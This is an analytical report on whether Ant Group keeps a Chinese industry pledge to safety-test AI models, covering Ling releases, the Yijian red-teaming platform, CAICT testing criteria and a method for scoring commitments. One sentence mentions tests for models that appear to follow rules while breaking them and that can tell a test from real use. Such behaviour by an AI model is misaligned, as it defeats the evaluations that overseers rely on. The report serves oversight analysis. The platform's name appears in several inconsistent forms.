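Ant released its newest model, Ling-3.2-air, on 24 November 2026. IT之家's *蚂蚁Ling-3.2-air模型发布并开源* (2026) compares it with the previous generation, Ling-3.0-flash-VL. The score rose from 26.40 to 58.28 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can solve problems in real software projects, and from 15.7% to 61% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automated workflows. The article gives only ability scores, but a news report could easily leave out safety results, so this is weak evidence about what Ant tested. A jump that large is a good reason to test the model's safety again, because a model that gets much better at acting for its user can also do more damage when it goes wrong.

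Ant released the weights of Ling-3.2-air under the MIT licence, according to TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026), so anyone can run it on their own computers. Ant can use Tianjian to protect a model it hosts, but not copies that other people run. Testing before release therefore matters more for Ling than for a model that runs only on Ant's servers.

Ant has also been releasing models quickly. It launched Ling-3.0-flash on 24 July 2026 and released its weights on 7 August, and a smaller model, Ling-3.0-tiny, followed four days later, according to 智东西's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026). TechNode's *Ant Group launches finance-tuned Ling model, plans to open-source it next week* (2026) describes a finance version that came out in late August. Ling-3.2-flash, with 560 billion parameters, came out on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Ant launches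 Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026). Under Commitment II, Ant should have tested each of these models before release.

The same is true of the base versions of Ling-3.0-flash and Ling-3.0-tiny, which Ant released on 20 August. These had not gone through post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The pledge does not exempt base models.

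Ant published the weights of Ling-3.0-flash along with results for coding, agent tasks, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and long documents. One of the agent tests simulates banking customers. The release included no safety results and no mention of Yitianjian.

A year earlier, Ant's Ling Team (2025) listed in *Every Activation Boosted* the 36 benchmarks it used to evaluate the finished Ling 2.0 models. None of those it named is a safety test. Four are listed under "alignment", a term that often refers to safety, but they cover difficult user requests, two kinds of writing, and multi-turn conversations.

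*Every Step Evolves* (2025), published two days before the Ling 2.0 report, describes how the same team trained Ring-1T. The team removed toxic or harmful samples from the training data and named safety as one aim of the final training stage. These steps could make the model safer, but they don't measure whether it is safe.

The March 2025 example is *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the technical report on the earlier models Ling-Lite and Ling-Plus. It includes two safety tests and two tests of over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. The developers also trained the models on preferred and rejected answers, partly to make their responses harmless.

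This is the best public sign that Ant tests its own models for safety, and it is more specific than any of Yitianjian's publicity. But no known document connects these tests to Yijian. Ant may also have run some of them before it signed the pledge.

Ant probably tested at least some of its later models, since it owns a testing platform and works under rules that require safety assessments. The pledge allows it to keep the results to itself, and outsiders can't tell which models it tested or how they performed.

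### The commitment, part by part

Some parts of Commitment II have much better evidence than others. Below, a part counts as "shown" if someone other than Ant has confirmed it or can check it from public material.

| Part of the commitment | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A way to test models for safety | CAICT and Tsinghua helped launch Yijian, but only Ant describes how well it works | Existence shown; quality asserted by Ant only |
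| Dedicated simulation and red-teaming experts | Ant has a security lab, and its staff have presented Yijian in public | Asserted by Ant only |
| Safety tests on Ant's own models | Four tests of early Ling models, two of them for over-refusal | Asserted by Ant only |
| Tests before release | Ant says developers use Yijian before deployment, but has published no dated test for a named release | Asserted by Ant only, and only in general terms |
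| Tests before updates | None known | Not shown |
| Reliable general understanding and reasoning | Many benchmark scores, with public weights that let others repeat the tests | Ability shown; reliability only partly |
| Reliable performance in finance and healthcare | One benchmark for each among the 36 for Ling 2.0 | Ability shown; safety not shown |
| Reliable performance in education and law | No benchmark devoted to either among the 36 | Not shown |

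It is hard to judge whether Ant meets the requirement for experts. Yijian uses a generative model to write its attack prompts, and a program doesn't count as a red-teaming expert, though the people who build it, choose its targets and read its reports could. Ant has named several of the people behind the platform, but it has not said who attacks Ling or Ring before a release, or whether anyone can delay a launch because of what they find.

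The platform uses FinanceReasoning as its finance benchmark and MedXpertQA as its healthcare benchmark. Benchmark scores are averages, and a model could answer most medical questions correctly but still be dangerously confident about the rest, or fail when a worried patient describes symptoms badly. Ant would need to test for these failures separately.

CAICT's criteria for thorough testing are more demanding than the pledge. CAICT says a professional security team should attack the model as an outsider would, including over several turns of conversation and across different media. Testers should also look for hallucinations, meaning answers that conflict with known facts or with what the user said. CAICT also describes newer tests for models that appear to follow the rules while breaking them in substance, such as setups that make it hard for a model to distinguish a test from real use.

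Public descriptions of Yijian mostly fit the first of these. Hallucination is the more worrying gap for a company that runs a health app. In CAICT's tests, language models hallucinated in more than 10% of outputs, and models that handle several kinds of media did so in more than 30%. These figures are a reason for Ant to test for hallucination, but CAICT does not say which models it tested, so they don't show how often Ling hallucinates.

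### Whether the pledge changed anything

A sceptic could still argue that the pledge made no difference, because Ant already had Yijian when it signed and had a legal reason to use it. CAICT describes Chinese regulation as centred on algorithm filing, safety assessment and enforcement campaigns. It advises companies to complete a safety assessment and an official filing before a generative AI service goes live. A company that does this already meets a good part of Commitment II.

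One reply is that a pledge can bring existing practice into the open, as happened to some extent across the industry with the July 2025 disclosures. This effect is hard to see for Ant, which was promoting Yijian at conferences long before the pledge and has made no known statement linking the two.

The other reply is that the pledge covers more than the law does, which looks right on paper. The legal step that CAICT describes applies when a *service* goes live, while Commitment II applies when a company releases or updates a *model*. If Ant releases Ling's weights for download, the pledge clearly applies. The legal duty might also apply, depending on the detailed rules and on whether Ant also offers the model as a service. The pledge's promises on reliability also go further than keeping illegal content out of answers.

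It is much less clear that the pledge has led Ant to do anything extra. Ant published finance and medical benchmarks for Ling 2.0, but developers publish scores like these to compete with each other, whether or not they have made a pledge. The safety tests in the March 2025 report are more likely to be an effect of the pledge. But if the pledge had made Ant more open about safety, the benchmark list seven months later would probably have included safety tests too.

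The public evidence so far favours the sceptic's view of Ant. That could change if the commitments become law, as earlier AIIA documents partly did, or if CAICT starts checking what companies tell it. It would also change if Ant's disclosure turned out to describe tests it introduced after signing.

### Outside opinion

CAICT, which helped launch Yijian, is the outside body closest to Ant. It also drafted the pledge, so it has some interest in the scheme looking successful. Even so, it says that China's industry has no agreed safety benchmark, that results from different organisations are hard to compare, and that specialised tests for sensitive fields such as finance and medicine cover few situations. Even if Ant published Yijian's results, they would be hard to compare with Alibaba's or Tencent's.

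CAICT has tried to fix this with a shared test, the AI Safety Benchmark, which it runs through AIIA with more than 30 organisations. The benchmark uses over 20 attack methods and more than a million pieces of test data. The updated 2025 version covers content, protection, applications, particular settings and frontier risks. The benchmark could provide an outside check on Ling and Ring, but CAICT's report on its safety work includes no scores for either.

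CAICT proposes testing whether companies' disclosures are true, and mentions doing so through regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision, and through cooperation with third parties. Its example is a Singaporean pilot in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common framework, and the organisers published the findings. A similar exercise for the Chinese signatories would help a lot, especially if the testers could choose which models to examine.

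Singer is more independent of Ant and more positive about the pledge. Writing for Carnegie in January 2025, he saw it as part of a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in China and the United States that AI needs safeguards. But the companies had signed only five weeks earlier, so he was judging their promises, and there was little evidence yet of whether they would keep them.

By October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues had called compliance with safety commitments a "key indicator" of how seriously Chinese developers take safety. They wrote that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

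That verdict should not be held against Ant. Singer notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit. A few more companies joined later, and CAICT counts 20 signatories by September 2025, up from 16, but nothing in either source suggests that Ant was among them. The Seoul commitments, which include red lines, are also stricter than Ant's pledge. The Seoul signatories' record is little more than a reason not to assume that a company will keep a promise because it signed one.

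The reader replied to Elmgren and colleagues that major companies had already disclosed their practices. That is a fair correction to anyone who thought the companies had signed the pledge and then gone quiet. But a disclosure is the company's own account, so it is better evidence that the company has described its practices than that it has kept the pledge.

Elmgren and colleagues also help explain why nobody has settled whether the platform meets the pledge. In 2024, a Communist Party decision called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected a national institute that would test advanced models. China instead created the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that later put its name to the expanded Framework. As of October 2025, the association had no dedicated staff or budget, and it was not set up to do its own evaluations.

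Some of its members do test models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI to analyze frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models, partly using software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Outside testing is therefore possible in China, and Ling would be easy to test because its weights are public.

Neither of the two articles discusses Yitianjian. Singer and his colleagues assess the pledge and Chinese AI safety in general, so their views are relevant to how much to trust a signatory's promises, but not to how well Ant's platform works.

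### What a systematic check would involve

Researchers have checked a similar set of promises by American companies more closely. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government, most of them in 2023. For each company, they looked for answers to 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether it does internal red teaming, also uses outside red teams, and reports its safety evaluations.

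A company scored 1 on a question if its own published documents gave enough evidence, and 0 if they did not. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. A company could therefore score 0 because it broke its promise or because it kept the promise without publishing enough evidence. The main uncertainty about Ant is likewise what it can show from its own publications.

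The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. This may be partly because companies are reluctant to describe their security measures in public.

The same method would work for the Chinese pledge. The testing commitment might be split into six or seven questions, such as whether a company has a red team, whether it tests before release, and whether it tests again before updates, with similar questions about reliability and the named fields. Because Wang and colleagues accept a company's own documents as evidence, Ant would probably do better under their rules than in the table above. Its description of how developers use Yijian could earn a point for testing before deployment, even though the description names no model. Ant would still score poorly on testing before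 updates, and on reporting safety results if the scorers looked only at its recent models.

Wang and colleagues also recommend more precise promises that outsiders can verify. They suggest, for example, that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did for each promise and whether they changed anything because of it. CAICT followed up sooner than that, but a company could have answered its known questions, about safety teams and datasets, without saying whether it had changed anything since signing.
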